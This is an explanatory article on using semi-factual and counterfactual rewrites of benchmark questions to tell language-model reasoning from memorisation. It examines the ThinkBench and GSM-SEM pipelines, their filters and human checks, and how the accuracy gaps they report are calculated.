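# Testing whether language models reason or remember by rewriting benchmark questions: semi-factual and counterfactual edits

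## What semi-factual and counterfactual edits are, and what each can reveal

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare language models, the systems that produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two widely used benchmarks are GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. Developers publish accuracy figures when they release a new model, often as evidence of "reasoning". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers by Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, points out that these figures usually record only final answers.

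Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers may be in the text a language model learns from, much of which comes from the web. Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close equivalents, appear in a model's training data. When a contaminated model gets a question right, it may have worked the answer out or recalled it, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

A benchmark might ask how many rolls a baker has left after filling three trays with 12 rolls each and selling 10 rolls. A model could reach the correct answer, 26, by multiplying 3 by 12 and subtracting 10. A model that saw this exact question and its answer in training could instead give 26 without doing any arithmetic. This would be memorisation, which means recalling a stored question or answer rather than working the answer out. An observer can't tell from the answer alone which method the model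 used.

A semi-factual edit changes the wording, setting or facts of a question but leaves its correct answer the same. If a baker has three trays of 12 rolls and sells 10, 26 are left, and the answer is still 26 when the baker becomes a bookseller and the trays of rolls become shelves of atlases. A counterfactual edit changes a number, rule, fact or option so that the correct answer changes too. For example, if each tray holds 14 rolls, the baker has 32 left. Researchers apply edits like these to a whole benchmark, then compare a model's accuracy on the original and rewritten questions.

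### "Even if" and "if only"

Both names come from philosophy, where they describe conditional sentences. A counterfactual conditional concerns what would happen in some hypothetical case, usually one that did not come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Suzy, who throws a rock at a window, which shatters. If Suzy hadn't thrown the rock, the window wouldn't have shattered. Billy happened to be tying his shoes at the time, and even if he hadn't been, the window would still have shattered. The sentence about Suzy picks out a cause, and the sentence about Billy rules one out. (Philosophers now agree that causation is more complicated than this simple test, but they also agree that any theory of causation has to account for the link.)

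The philosopher Nelson Goodman treated "even if" sentences separately and called them semifactuals. His example, discussed in the lecture handout *Counterfactual conditionals* (2025), is a match that would not have lit even if someone had scratched it, perhaps because it was wet. Goodman's point was that people normally use such a sentence to deny a claim, in this case that scratching the match would have lit it.

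The psychologists McCloy and Byrne (2002), in *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, distinguish counterfactual from semifactual thoughts by what each one changes. Suppose you forget your umbrella and get wet. The counterfactual "If only I hadn't forgotten it, I wouldn't have got wet" changes both the forgetting and the outcome, while the semifactual "Even if I hadn't forgotten it, I would still have got wet" changes only the forgetting. McCloy and Byrne then tested how these thoughts affect people's judgements, using a story about an Olympic runner who takes a painkiller with known side-effects and narrowly misses a medal. "If only" thoughts about an earlier event led people to judge it more of a cause of the outcome, and "even if" thoughts led them to judge it less of one.

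The same distinction applies to the baker problem. "Even if the rolls had been atlases, 26 would be left" is semi-factual, because the answer doesn't depend on what the items are. "If the trays had held 14, 32 would be left" is counterfactual, because the answer depends on how many items each tray holds. A semi-factual edit tests whether a model's answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, and a counterfactual edit tests whether it changes by the right amount when a relevant detail does.

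Goodman noticed that a counterfactual depends on many unstated background facts. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes oxygen, a dry match and not much wind, and nobody has found an easy, non-circular way to say which facts to hold fixed. The baker question states that 10 rolls were sold, so a test builder who gives the shop 42 rolls doesn't have to decide whether it would have sold more. But when an edit changes a fact about the world, such as which city is a country's capital, no text lists the facts that stay fixed, and the test builder has to decide what else changes.

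### From explaining classifiers to testing them

Computer scientists first used the two terms in explainable AI, the field that tries to give people reasons for automated decisions. Its researchers had enthusiastically adopted counterfactual explanations, such as telling a rejected loan applicant that the system would have accepted the application if they had asked for slightly less. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, argued that the field had neglected semi-factual explanations. A semi-factual explanation of the same refusal would be that the system would still have rejected the application even if the applicant had asked for slightly less.

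They built a method that produces both kinds of explanation for image classifiers. It finds features of an image that would be unusual for another category and shifts them step by step towards that category's typical values. The result is a counterfactual image if the shifting continues until the classifier changes its label, and a semi-factual one if it stops just before that point. In one of their examples, the method opens the loop of a handwritten 9 until it looks rather like a 4, but the classifier still labels it a 9. Later work also focused on explanation. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024) describes a proposal by Kenny and Huang that semi-factuals best suit good news, as when a borrower with a loan at 5% interest learns that another bank would have lent at 2%.

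In explainable AI, a semi-factual is built so that the classifier's decision stays the same, whether or not that decision is correct. A semi-factual edit to a benchmark question instead keeps the correct answer the same and tests whether the model's answer changes.

The practice of editing text to change its correct label developed separately, as a way to make training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. A worker might replace "worst" with "wildest" and three stars with eight. The researchers then trained a bidirectional LSTM, a kind of neural network that predates today's chatbots, on the original reviews. It classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of revised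 ones, when guessing would get about half right. When trained on revised reviews instead, it classified 89.1% of revised reviews and 62.5% of originals correctly. Training on both kinds raised accuracy to 92.0% on revised reviews and 81.7% on originals.

These classifiers had learned words that happened to go with positive or negative reviews, such as mentions of a film's genre, and the edits broke that pattern. They had not memorised the test reviews, which Kaushik and colleagues kept out of the training data. The fall of more than 23 points happened without contamination, so a language model's lower score on rewritten questions is not enough to show that it memorised the originals.

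Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied label-changing edits to test data instead of training data. They asked the experts behind each dataset to alter test items slightly, usually so that the correct label changed. One item pairs a photograph with a true caption about two chow dogs standing face to face; changing "two" to "three" makes the caption false. Formally, a contrast set for an item x is a sample of items x′ within a small distance ε of x, each with its own correct label. In practice, the experts judged what counted as a small distance. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases. For many of the datasets, about a person-week of work produced around 1,000 test items.

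*ThinkBench*, by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), introduced semi-factual edits to language-model benchmarks under that name, rewriting competition mathematics and science questions. It cites Kenny and Keane for the idea, together with Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*. *ThinkBench* also describes its rewritten questions as "out-of-distribution", or OOD, a label that many such studies use. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, formally define test data as OOD when it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data (P_train ≠ P_test). A researcher can check this for a classifier trained on one known set of film reviews. For a model trained on a large part of the web, it is hard to say in what sense a question about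 atlases is outside the distribution while one about rolls is inside it, and "OOD" often means little more than "rewritten".

### Four models and three questions

Imagine four models that all answer the original rolls question correctly. The solver works out the answer. The exact-wording memoriser has stored the question word for word with its answer, and has no other way to find an answer. The recogniser has also stored the answer, but it can retrieve it from a rewritten version of the question because it matches on the outline of the problem (three of something, a dozen in each, ten gone). A model might become a recogniser, for example, by training on semantic duplicates, which are examples equivalent in content to a test question but worded differently. The template-follower has learned from many problems of the same form to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the last. It has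 never stored this question or its answer.

| Model | Original: 3 trays of 12 rolls, 10 sold | Semi-factual edit: 3 shelves of 12 atlases, 10 sold | Counterfactual edit: 3 trays of 14 rolls, 10 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 26 | 26 | 32 |
| Solver | 26 | 26 | 32 |
| Exact-wording memoriser | 26 | A guess, probably wrong | 26 or a guess, probably wrong |
| Recogniser | 26 | 26 | 26, wrong |
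| Template-follower | 26 | 26 | 32 |

A semi-factual edit catches only a model that has memorised the question's exact wording. A model that recognises the question despite the edit still passes, because its stored answer is also correct for the new question. This is a serious gap, because memorisation that survives such edits is the more worrying kind.

A counterfactual edit also exposes a model that recognises a question and recalls its answer. If the model answers 26 to the question about trays of 14, it has given the answer to the original question. An answer of 31 or 38 would more likely be an arithmetic mistake. A semi-factual edit can't provide this evidence because it leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a recalled answer and a worked-out answer are the same number.

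Semi-factual edits are useful mostly because they keep the original answer, while a counterfactual edit requires someone to supply a new one. For the baker problem, that takes a few seconds. For a hard competition problem, it means solving a new competition problem, and the changed numbers may leave it with no neat solution. Huang and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason for keeping the answer fixed in mathematics. Rewording is also much easier to automate. When Gardner and colleagues considered automating contrast sets, they noted that a program that can change an item's correct label usually presupposes a model that can already do the task.

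Neither edit in the table catches the template-follower, but a counterfactual edit that changes a relation in the problem might. The earlier counterfactual edit changed only a number. If the baker instead sells 10 rolls from each tray, the correct answer becomes 36 minus 30, or 6, while the recipe still produces 26. A model with two recipes and a rule for choosing between them would still pass. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, saying that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model has not learned the task as its designers meant it, but no one can write out every nearby variant, so a pass cannot show that it has.

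The choice of what to edit matters for the same reason. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* that models trained on counterfactually edited pairs come to rely on the features the editors changed and to ignore other features that also determine the label, an effect they call myopia. Tests can be too narrow in a similar way. If every rewrite of the rolls question changes the size of the trays and none changes the number sold, a model that always subtracts 10 will get them all right.

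Real models are not pure cases either. A model may solve one question and recall the next, so its accuracy on a benchmark mixes the rows of the table. Suppose that out of 100 questions a model solves 70, has the exact wording of 10, and recognises the other 20 in any wording. Leaving lucky guesses aside, it scores 100% on the original set, 90% after semi-factual edits and 70% after counterfactual ones. The semi-factual test has found a third of the memorised questions. And if the model handles 40 of the 70 "solved" questions by template, all three scores stay exactly where they are. (The sums also assume that the edits make no question harder and that the model never slips when it does work something out. Neither is safe to assume with a real model.)

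### Where memorisation ends and reasoning begins

The recogniser and the template-follower don't fit neatly into a two-way split between memory and reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues think the split is wrong and add a third category, "comprehension", between the two.

They define memorisation narrowly, as the near-exact reproduction of a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model has seen before. It typically survives only small changes of surface form. They define comprehension as learned associations between tokens that hold up under paraphrase and minor changes, and reasoning as a search through a chain of intermediate states, s₁, s₂ and so on. The model chooses each step based on the state it has reached, and stops at the first state that meets some condition set by the problem. Both the steps and the number of steps depend on the input. They trace this view of reasoning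 back to John Locke, who described the mind as searching for intermediate ideas when it cannot compare two ideas directly.

Two of their examples show why they want the middle category. In one MMLU question, the task is to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which a person who had never met the term could not derive from the question. Recall is the proper way to answer, so it would be odd to mark a model down for failing to reason. In another question, from a commonsense benchmark, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and one of the options is "populated areas". The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick it without a chain of reasoning.

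These definitions change what passing a test means for the four models. On the two-way split, a model that still answers correctly after a semi-factual edit has apparently not memorised the question, so one might conclude that it reasons. On the three-way split, comprehension would be enough to handle a paraphrase, so a pass leaves open whether the model reasoned. The recogniser then belongs with comprehension, since its recall survives rewording, even though most people would say that it has memorised the answer. The guide isn't entirely consistent about this. In discussing contamination, Nwadike and colleagues treat test questions "or near-duplicates" in the training data as reducing a test to memorisation, which would class at least some recognisers as memorising.

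The template-follower is the harder case, which the paper attributes to task contamination, a term from earlier work by Li and Flanigan. Task contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the benchmark's practice examples, as distinct from its test questions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may still need to reason to solve a fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may need only something like muscle memory to solve the next one. This can happen even if no test questions have leaked, in which case a check for leaked questions would find nothing.

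A fair objection is that practice affects people in much the same way. An accountant who has totalled thousands of invoices does the next one by habit, but few would say she can no longer reason about invoices. Nwadike and colleagues would presumably answer that reasoning depends on whether the steps adapt when the problem requires it. That standard is reasonable but demanding, and the rolls question doesn't meet it, because it always takes the same two steps, a multiplication and then a subtraction. They accept that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can carry out a fixed sequence of operations in a single pass, with no search. By their definition, even the solver need not be reasoning about the rolls. Anyone who counts ordinary working-out as reasoning will disagree, and no rewritten question can settle this, because they disagree about what the word should mean.

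They propose examining the written steps instead of relying on final answers, checking whether each step is valid and whether the steps reflect how the model reached its answer. On long problems, an observer could learn a good deal from this that a score wouldn't show. But on the rolls question, the solver and the template-follower could both write the same valid steps, 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 10 = 26.

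## How rewrites that keep the answer are generated and checked

A semi-factual edit keeps the original answer, so a large test set can take little work to make. ThinkBench, the rewritten benchmark by Huang and colleagues, contains 2,912 questions but uses only the 728 answers that came with the originals.

A published set of rewrites can also leak into training data, so it guards against memorisation only for a while. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) propose generating a new set for each test and grading responses against the original answers. They rewrite school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Two earlier rewritten versions of GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, often change the numbers or the operations, and every such change requires a new answer.

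Reusing the old answers saves work only if they are still correct. A language model writes the new questions, and if it drops a condition or muddles a sentence, the old key may mark a correct solution wrong. In the scores, this looks the same as a model failing because it can no longer recall a memorised answer. Both pipelines therefore have more steps for checking questions than for writing them.

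### Writing the new question

Huang and colleagues started from three sets of questions. AIME-500 has 500 problems from the 1983 to 2023 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for top US high-school students. AIME 2024 has the 30 problems from 2024, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Their pipeline produces four new versions of each question, one in a new scenario and three with added noise.

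Five agents, each a language model with one narrow job, produce the new scenario:

1. A rephrasing agent proposes a setting, such as the growth rates of two plant species.
2. A verifier agent checks that the core of the problem can move into that setting.
3. Another rephrasing agent rewrites the problem piece by piece, usually one sentence at a time, using the pieces it has already rewritten as a reference.
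4. Another verifier checks that each new piece keeps its original meaning, agrees with the earlier pieces and fits the setting.
5. A last verifier compares the finished question with the original, to make sure that no information has gone missing and that the setting makes sense.

If a check fails, the pipeline repeats that step. It generates only one scenario per question, which Huang and colleagues attribute to cost.

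For multiple-choice questions, the pipeline also rewords some of the options and shuffles their order. Huang and colleagues give an example from a side test on MMLU, a question about which moral theory the philosopher Peter Carruthers applies to animals. The correct option, "contractualism", moves from D to B, and "virtue ethics" becomes "ethics of character". A model that had stored only the letter D would now get the question wrong. The mathematics rewrites have no equivalent, so a model that had stored the answer 25 would still get the question right.

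The noise edits come from three older tools for testing language software. TextBugger changes characters within a word, while CheckList and StressTest add irrelevant text. In the printed examples, one question has the string "5XeflW1ZJc" added at the end, another has "and true is true" added, and "There exist" becomes "Ix exist", an unlikely typing error. A verifier checks that the question is still understandable.

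These edits test whether a model copes with messy input, and conference slides by Huang and colleagues describe them that way. They are a weak test of memorisation. They only mangle a word or add a few characters, so even a model that had memorised only the exact wording could probably retrieve its answer. They make up three-quarters of ThinkBench (2,184 of its 2,912 questions).

ThinkBench first appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and Huang and colleagues presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The pipeline appears unchanged, since the slides show the same scenario steps and noise edits as the preprint. In the published abstract, they report the same 2,912 questions and 16 language models, and add a link to their data and code. Models trained since that release may have seen the rewritten questions too.

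Singh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K and generated ten rewrites of each, using two prompts. One prompt gives a model only the worked solution and tells it to write a question that fits. GSM8K suits this method because its solutions spell out every step. For example, a model could write many other stories to fit the solution to a question about a 10-foot shark with two 6-inch remoras attached. That solution multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12 inches, converts that to 1 foot, and divides by 10 to get 10% of the shark's length.

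The other prompt gives the model the original question and tells it to change the "core facts" while keeping the numbers and the underlying problem. In its worked example, a question in which Susan has baked 100 cookies for her 6 nephews and her husband takes 4 becomes one in which Mala has baked 100 cupcakes for her 6 cousins and 4 are spoiled. Each child gets 16 in both versions.

Working from the solution gives a model more freedom, but it may then write an entirely different problem. Singh and colleagues also tried their method on puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, an older reasoning benchmark. One puzzle lists where witnesses saw Emily during the day and asks when she could have gone to the soccer field. Ruling out the times when she was elsewhere leaves 2pm to 8pm. The rewrite describes a restaurant with a happy hour from 2pm to 5pm and dinner from 5pm to 10pm, and asks for the period that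 covers both. The correct answer is 2pm to 10pm, which is not among the options. The key still gives 2pm to 8pm, and a model can pick it because the other three options all end by 2pm. The rewrite therefore no longer tests whether a model can rule out times, as the original puzzle was meant to do.

### Discarding faulty and repetitive questions

ThinkBench uses verifier agents to catch bad rewrites. GSM-SEM generates all its candidates first, then runs them through a series of filters.

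The first is a simple program that compares the numbers in the rewrite with those in the original. It would catch a rewrite in which a tray holds 14 rolls instead of 12, but miss one that changes "sells 10 rolls" to "sells 10 rolls from each tray", which changes the answer while keeping the same numbers.

Some changes to the numbers also seem to pass the checks. One GSM8K question asks what a man named Watson earned in April, given his weekly hours, hourly pay and weekly bonus. The original doesn't say how many weeks to count, but the rewrite says four, which makes the problem easier. Two rewrites of another problem describe a shopper's change, one as $11 and the other as 1% of her money. The second needs an extra calculation, and Singh and colleagues found that models often had more trouble with it.

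Next, GPT-4o reads each question with the old answer and replies "True" if the answer "looks correct" or "False" if it doesn't. Singh and colleagues wrote the instructions for this check after two people had labelled 70 sample rewrites. Because GPT-4o sees the answer from the start, it can approve a plausible match without solving the problem. This validation stage removed about 20% of the 1,000 candidates.

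Singh and colleagues express the remaining filters as a single acceptance rule. Let x be the original question, v a candidate rewrite, S the rewrites kept so far and D the final set. Then:

v ∈ D ⇔ s(x, v) ≤ τ ∧ max s(v, x′) ≤ τ for x′ ∈ S ∧ (c(v) < 1 ∨ s(x, v) ∈ [α, β])

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The function s measures how similar two questions are, τ is a limit of 0.85, and c(v) is the level of agreement among three models that attempt the rewrite.

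To calculate s, a program counts how often each word occurs in each question and treats the two lists of counts as vectors, a and b. It then takes the cosine of the angle between them, s = a·b / (|a| |b|). The result is 1 if both questions use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words.

Suppose the original question reads "A baker fills three trays with 12 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The word "rolls" occurs three times and 15 other words occur once each, so the squared length of the vector is 9 + 15 = 24. The table compares the original with four edited versions whose vectors have the same squared length.

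| Edit to the baker question | Similarity to the original | Within the 0.85 limit? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baker" becomes "bookseller" | 23/24 = 0.96 | No | 26 |
| "rolls" becomes "buns" throughout | 15/24 = 0.63 | Yes | 26 |
| Bookseller, shelves and atlases | 13/24 = 0.54 | Yes | 26 |
| 12 and 10 change places | 24/24 = 1 | No | 18 |

The first condition, s(x, v) ≤ τ, rejects rewrites that are too similar to the original. As the table shows, it measures similarity in wording, not meaning. Replacing one repeated noun is enough to pass, even though the problem is essentially the same. Swapping two numbers changes the answer but leaves the similarity at exactly 1.

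The second condition applies the same similarity limit between a new rewrite and every rewrite already kept. Without it, ten attempts at rewriting one question might all produce stories about cupcakes. Together, the two conditions removed about 10% of the candidates that had passed validation.

The last condition is the strictness filter. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each attempt the rewrite. If their results differ, c(v) is below 1 and the rewrite stays. If all three succeed, it stays only if its similarity to the original lies between α and β. Singh and colleagues reason that a question every model gets right may be too easy because the rewrite either simplified the problem or barely changed it. They tried six settings, and the counts below are for the GSM8K rewrites that also passed human review.

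| Setting | Similarity band for rewrites that all three models solve | Rewrites left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 685 |
| Min | 0.30 to 0.70 | 498 |
| Min-med | 0.35 to 0.65 | 386 |
| Med | 0.40 to 0.60 | 300 |
| Med-max | 0.45 to 0.55 | 199 |
| Max | None allowed | 111 |

Their main results use the "med" setting. The atlas question, at 0.54, would stay under this setting, while the buns question, at 0.63, would stay only if at least one of the three models got it wrong. The filter is more likely to keep questions that some model has already failed, so it also increases the measured fall in accuracy.

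Singh and colleagues say they used the three models only for filtering, but their appendix lists Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o among the five models that wrote the questions, and GPT-4o was also the judge. GPT-4o could therefore write a question, approve its answer and then help decide whether it was too easy. This makes the checks less independent than they sound, though it doesn't directly favour any of the 14 models the study tests, because none of the three filtering models is among them.

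The number check, the judge and the people who review the questions afterwards have to catch any rewrite that makes the old answer wrong, because the acceptance rule doesn't test for this.

### What human reviewers checked

Three undergraduates who were good at mathematics reviewed ThinkBench's rewrites of all 30 AIME 2024 questions, for $2.50 per entry. They judged that the old answer matched the new question in every case. Their instructions were to read the original question, its answer and the rewrite, note any change in numbers, operations or conditions, and then mark the answer as consistent or inconsistent. They did not have to solve the rewritten problem. This is a sensible way to catch an altered number, but a reviewer who already knows the intended meaning may not notice that the new wording is ambiguous.

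The check covered 30 of the 728 new scenarios, or about 4%, all from a single year's exam. Even if those 30 had been a random sample, finding no faulty ones would not rule out a fair number of errors in the full set. If 9.5% of all the scenarios were faulty, a random sample of 30 would contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The check did not cover GPQA Diamond, and one printed example from that set has problems. The original question asks what forms when cyclohexanone reacts with the base LDA, then benzaldehyde, then excess diethylaminosulfur trifluoride. The rewrite makes this easier by explaining that the first reactions form an enolate and then an aldol product, which the original left the solver to work out. It also misleadingly describes diethylaminosulfur trifluoride as a reagent for sulfur-based changes, when chemists use it to add fluorine. OpenAI's o1-preview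 answered the original correctly and the rewrite incorrectly. It called the reagent a fluorinating agent both times, so the false description probably did not cause the error.

The extra text in that example is not unusual. The average question length rises from 51.1 to 61.2 for AIME-500 and from 67.7 to 85.2 for GPQA Diamond, which Huang and colleagues describe as similar. The averages for the rewrites understate the length of the new scenarios because they include three noise edits that add almost nothing. If the lengths are in words and the noise edits add about five words between them, the new scenarios must average about 87 words for AIME-500, roughly 70% longer than the originals, and 133 for GPQA Diamond, nearly twice as long.

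The human review of GSM-SEM was much more extensive, covering every released question. Reviewers checked whether each rewrite kept the important numbers, still matched its answer, and made sense. A question about a shark walking along a road, for example, would fail the last check. The main text reports that two reviewers checked each question and that fewer than 3% of questions were below standard. The appendix gives different figures for the GSM8K rewrites. It reports three reviewers per question, with disagreements settled by majority vote, and 20 rejections among 518 questions (3.9%) at the "min" setting. The released sets contain only questions that passed.

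The reviewers agreed well on whether the answers still matched. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.725. Kappa was only 0.279 on whether the questions made sense, although the reviewers gave the same verdict 98.1% of the time. Singh and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when almost everything passes. But there were too few failures to tell how reliably the reviewers would spot an incoherent question.

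Human review rejected 3.9% of the questions that had passed the number check, the judge and the similarity filters. That is low for machine-written questions. When Singh and colleagues paraphrased GSM8K questions for comparison, manual inspection rejected 14 out of 500, or 2.8%. But anyone who reruns the pipeline without human review, as its design is meant to allow, should expect about one faulty question in 26, which matters when accuracy falls by only a few percentage points. People have checked the released sets, but these are public and fixed, so later models can memorise them. Newly generated questions avoid that problem, but so far they need another human review to remove the faulty ones.

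Faults in the starting questions can also carry over into the rewrites. Singh and colleagues applied their pipeline to GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus as well as GSM8K, which produced another 2,525 and 1,436 questions respectively. They noticed that some GSM-Symbolic questions were already incomplete. One asks how much Andre's six cod will sell for but gives the weights of only the first, the second and the last. A rewrite that kept those facts would be unsolvable too.

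### Whether the rewritten questions are out-of-distribution

Huang and colleagues call all their rewrites out-of-distribution, but neither project tests whether its questions meet the formal definition, which is hard to apply to language models. A pipeline can, however, produce questions that are new when written and worded differently from the originals.

How much the rewrites differ from the original questions depends on the measure. By word counts, the GSM8K rewrites are further from the originals than paraphrases, GSM-Symbolic or GSM-Plus are. Singh and colleagues also compared the sets using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. By this measure, the GSM8K rewrites largely overlapped with GSM-Symbolic, which fills templates with new names and numbers, so a new story seems to have moved the questions about as far from the originals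 as new names and numbers did.

The label also fits awkwardly because language models wrote the questions. Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 generated questions for GSM-SEM and are also among the 14 models tested on them. A question that GPT-4.1 wrote is a sample from GPT-4.1's own distribution over text, given the prompt. The strangest text in either project is probably ThinkBench's noise, such as the string "5XeflW1ZJc", which has no bearing on how to solve the problem.

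A more useful check for detecting memorisation is whether a model that had memorised the original question could still recognise the rewrite. It easily could in ThinkBench's plant-growth example. The original problem is to find xy, given real numbers x and y greater than 1 with log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10. Bringing the exponents down gives x · log_x(y) = 10 and 4y · log_y(x) = 10. Because log_x(y) and log_y(x) are reciprocals, multiplying the two equations gives 4xy = 100, so xy = 25.

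In the rewrite, x and y are the growth rates of two plant species, but the equation is unchanged and the question still asks for xy. The story doesn't help solve the problem, and it inaccurately describes the equation as the result of "the growth rate of one species raised to the power of the other". Anyone who had memorised the equation and its answer could answer the question without using the story.

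GPT-4o nevertheless solved the original, bringing the exponents down and reaching 25 in a few lines, but failed the rewrite. There it tried trial and error, arrived at 125 and then gave 400 as its final answer. Keeping the equation in the rewrite did not guarantee a correct answer, whether the model recalled it or calculated it. But Huang and colleagues ran each question only once, with some randomness in the model's responses, so the difference may be due to chance.

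Other competition problems are hard to disguise for the same reason: the formula is most of the problem. One original asks for the remainder when 6⁸³ + 8⁸³ is divided by 49. The rewrite asks how many flashes of light are left over when the flashes in the 83rd pattern are grouped into sets of 49. The expression 6ⁿ + 8ⁿ is still there, as are 83 and 49. (The pattern would contain about 10⁷⁵ flashes.)

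School arithmetic problems have more story to change, but GSM-SEM deliberately keeps the numbers, which helps preserve the answer. Few other problems are likely to combine the same four or five numbers, so a model might recognise a question from its numbers even when every noun is different.

Singh and colleagues found a response in which Llama 4 Maverick seems to have recalled the answer to the original question. That question mixes 20 litres of grape drink, two-fifths of it water, with 15 litres of peach drink that is "four-sixths" water, after 6 litres of the peach drink have spilled. The grape drink contains 8 litres of water and the remaining 9 litres of peach drink contain 6, so the answer is 14. A faulty rewrite kept the volumes but made the peach drink 60% water, which changes the answer to 8 + 5.4 = 13.4. The model still answered 14. It began by calculating that two-thirds of the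 9 litres were water, a fraction that matches the original but appears nowhere in the rewrite. The mistake had turned a semi-factual edit into a counterfactual one. If the rewrite had been correct, the apparently recalled answer would have been scored as a success.

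## How the score gap is calculated, and what can produce one without memorisation

Each model gets two scores, one on the original benchmark questions and one on the rewritten ones. Researchers usually treat a lower score on the rewritten questions as evidence of memorisation. The size of the drop also depends on how they calculate it and which rewrites they keep, and either choice can produce a drop in a model that has memorised nothing.

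### Points and percentages

Let A be a model's accuracy on the original set and B its accuracy on the rewritten set. The absolute gap is A − B, in percentage points. The relative gap is (A − B)/A, the share of its original accuracy that the model loses. A model that falls from 80% to 72% has an absolute gap of 8 points and a relative gap of 10%. Singh and colleagues report both, and call the relative gap the performance drop rate, defined by the equivalent formula 1 − B/A. Huang and colleagues report relative gaps, writing a fall as a negative number.

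Whether the absolute or the relative gap is more informative depends on what caused the drop in score. Suppose a model has memorised the exact wording of 10 questions in 100 and can't solve them any other way. If it can solve 70 of the rest, its score falls from 80% to 70% when the questions are rewritten, a relative gap of 12.5%. If it can solve only 10 of the rest, its score falls from 20% to 10%, a relative gap of 50%. The absolute gap is 10 points in both cases, which is the share of questions memorised. Suppose instead that no model has memorised anything, but the new wording makes each model get one in ten of the questions it could otherwise solve wrong. The relative gap is then 10% for every model, while the absolute gap is 8 points for a model that started at 80% and 2 points for one that started at 20%.

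The relative gap can make a small change look large when a model scores poorly. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, solved 6 of the 500 problems in AIME-500, ThinkBench's set of older competition problems. Its accuracy fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, which Huang and colleagues report as a gap of −50%. OpenAI's o1-preview lost far more points, falling from 74.2% to 65.9%, but its relative gap was only −11.2%.

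The headline figures have this distortion too, because they average relative gaps over models. For AIME-500, Huang and colleagues give an average relative fall of 24.9%. The same 16 models' average accuracy fell from 42.5% to 35.2%, a drop of 7.3 points, or 17% of the starting figure. For the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the average relative fall is 11.8%. Four models solved none of those originals, so they have no relative gap. Another, Gemma-2-27B, solved one original, and its gap of −50% is the largest in the average. The average relative fall for the other 11 models is 8.3%.

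A relative gap can't be smaller than the absolute gap, because dividing by an accuracy of 100% or less never makes a number smaller. But Singh and colleagues report an average fall of 4.02 points on their GSM8K rewrites and an average performance drop rate of 3.28%, so the two figures can't come from the same accuracies. They may have weighted the questions differently for each figure. They describe averaging the rewrites of each original question first and then averaging over the 100 originals, but their formula for the drop rate averages over all rewrites at once, so an original with ten surviving rewrites would count for more than an original with two. Because of this discrepancy, the figures below are in points.

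### Taking the worst of three results

Huang and colleagues combine a model's results on the new scenarios and the three kinds of noise edit into one score:

Acc(OOD) = ½ (min(a₁, a₂, a₃) + s)

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the results on the three noise versions, and s is the result on the new scenario. The formula gives half the weight to the new scenario and half to the worst of the three noise results. The model gets one attempt at the original question, and no minimum is taken.

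ThinkBench doesn't discuss how this scoring affects a model that has memorised nothing. Suppose such a model has the same probability p of solving each of the five versions of a question, and that each result is an independent sample, marked 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Its expected score on the original is p. The worst of the three noise results is 1 only if all three are right, which happens with probability p³. The expected score on the rewrites is therefore (p + p³)/2, and the gap is (p − p³)/2.

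| Solve probability on every question | Original score | Score under the formula | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 8.6 points | 9.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 66% | 14.4 points | 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% | 18.8 points | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 5.0 points | 49.5% |

The relative gap is (1 − p²)/2, so it approaches 50% as the model gets weaker. A weak model could lose nearly half its score this way without having memorised any questions.

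The table assumes that the model has the same chance of solving every question, which produces the largest gap for a given mean accuracy. This is because the curve p − p³ is concave (it bends downwards) between 0 and 1, so the average of its values at several points is at most its value at the average point. The gap shrinks as the chances vary more between questions. For example, if a model with a mean accuracy of 80% always solves half the questions and has a 0.6 chance on each of the others, the formula gives 70%. If it always solves 80 questions in 100 and never solves the other 20, the formula gives 80%, and there is no gap. Real models presumably fall between having the same chance on every question and this all-or-nothing pattern.

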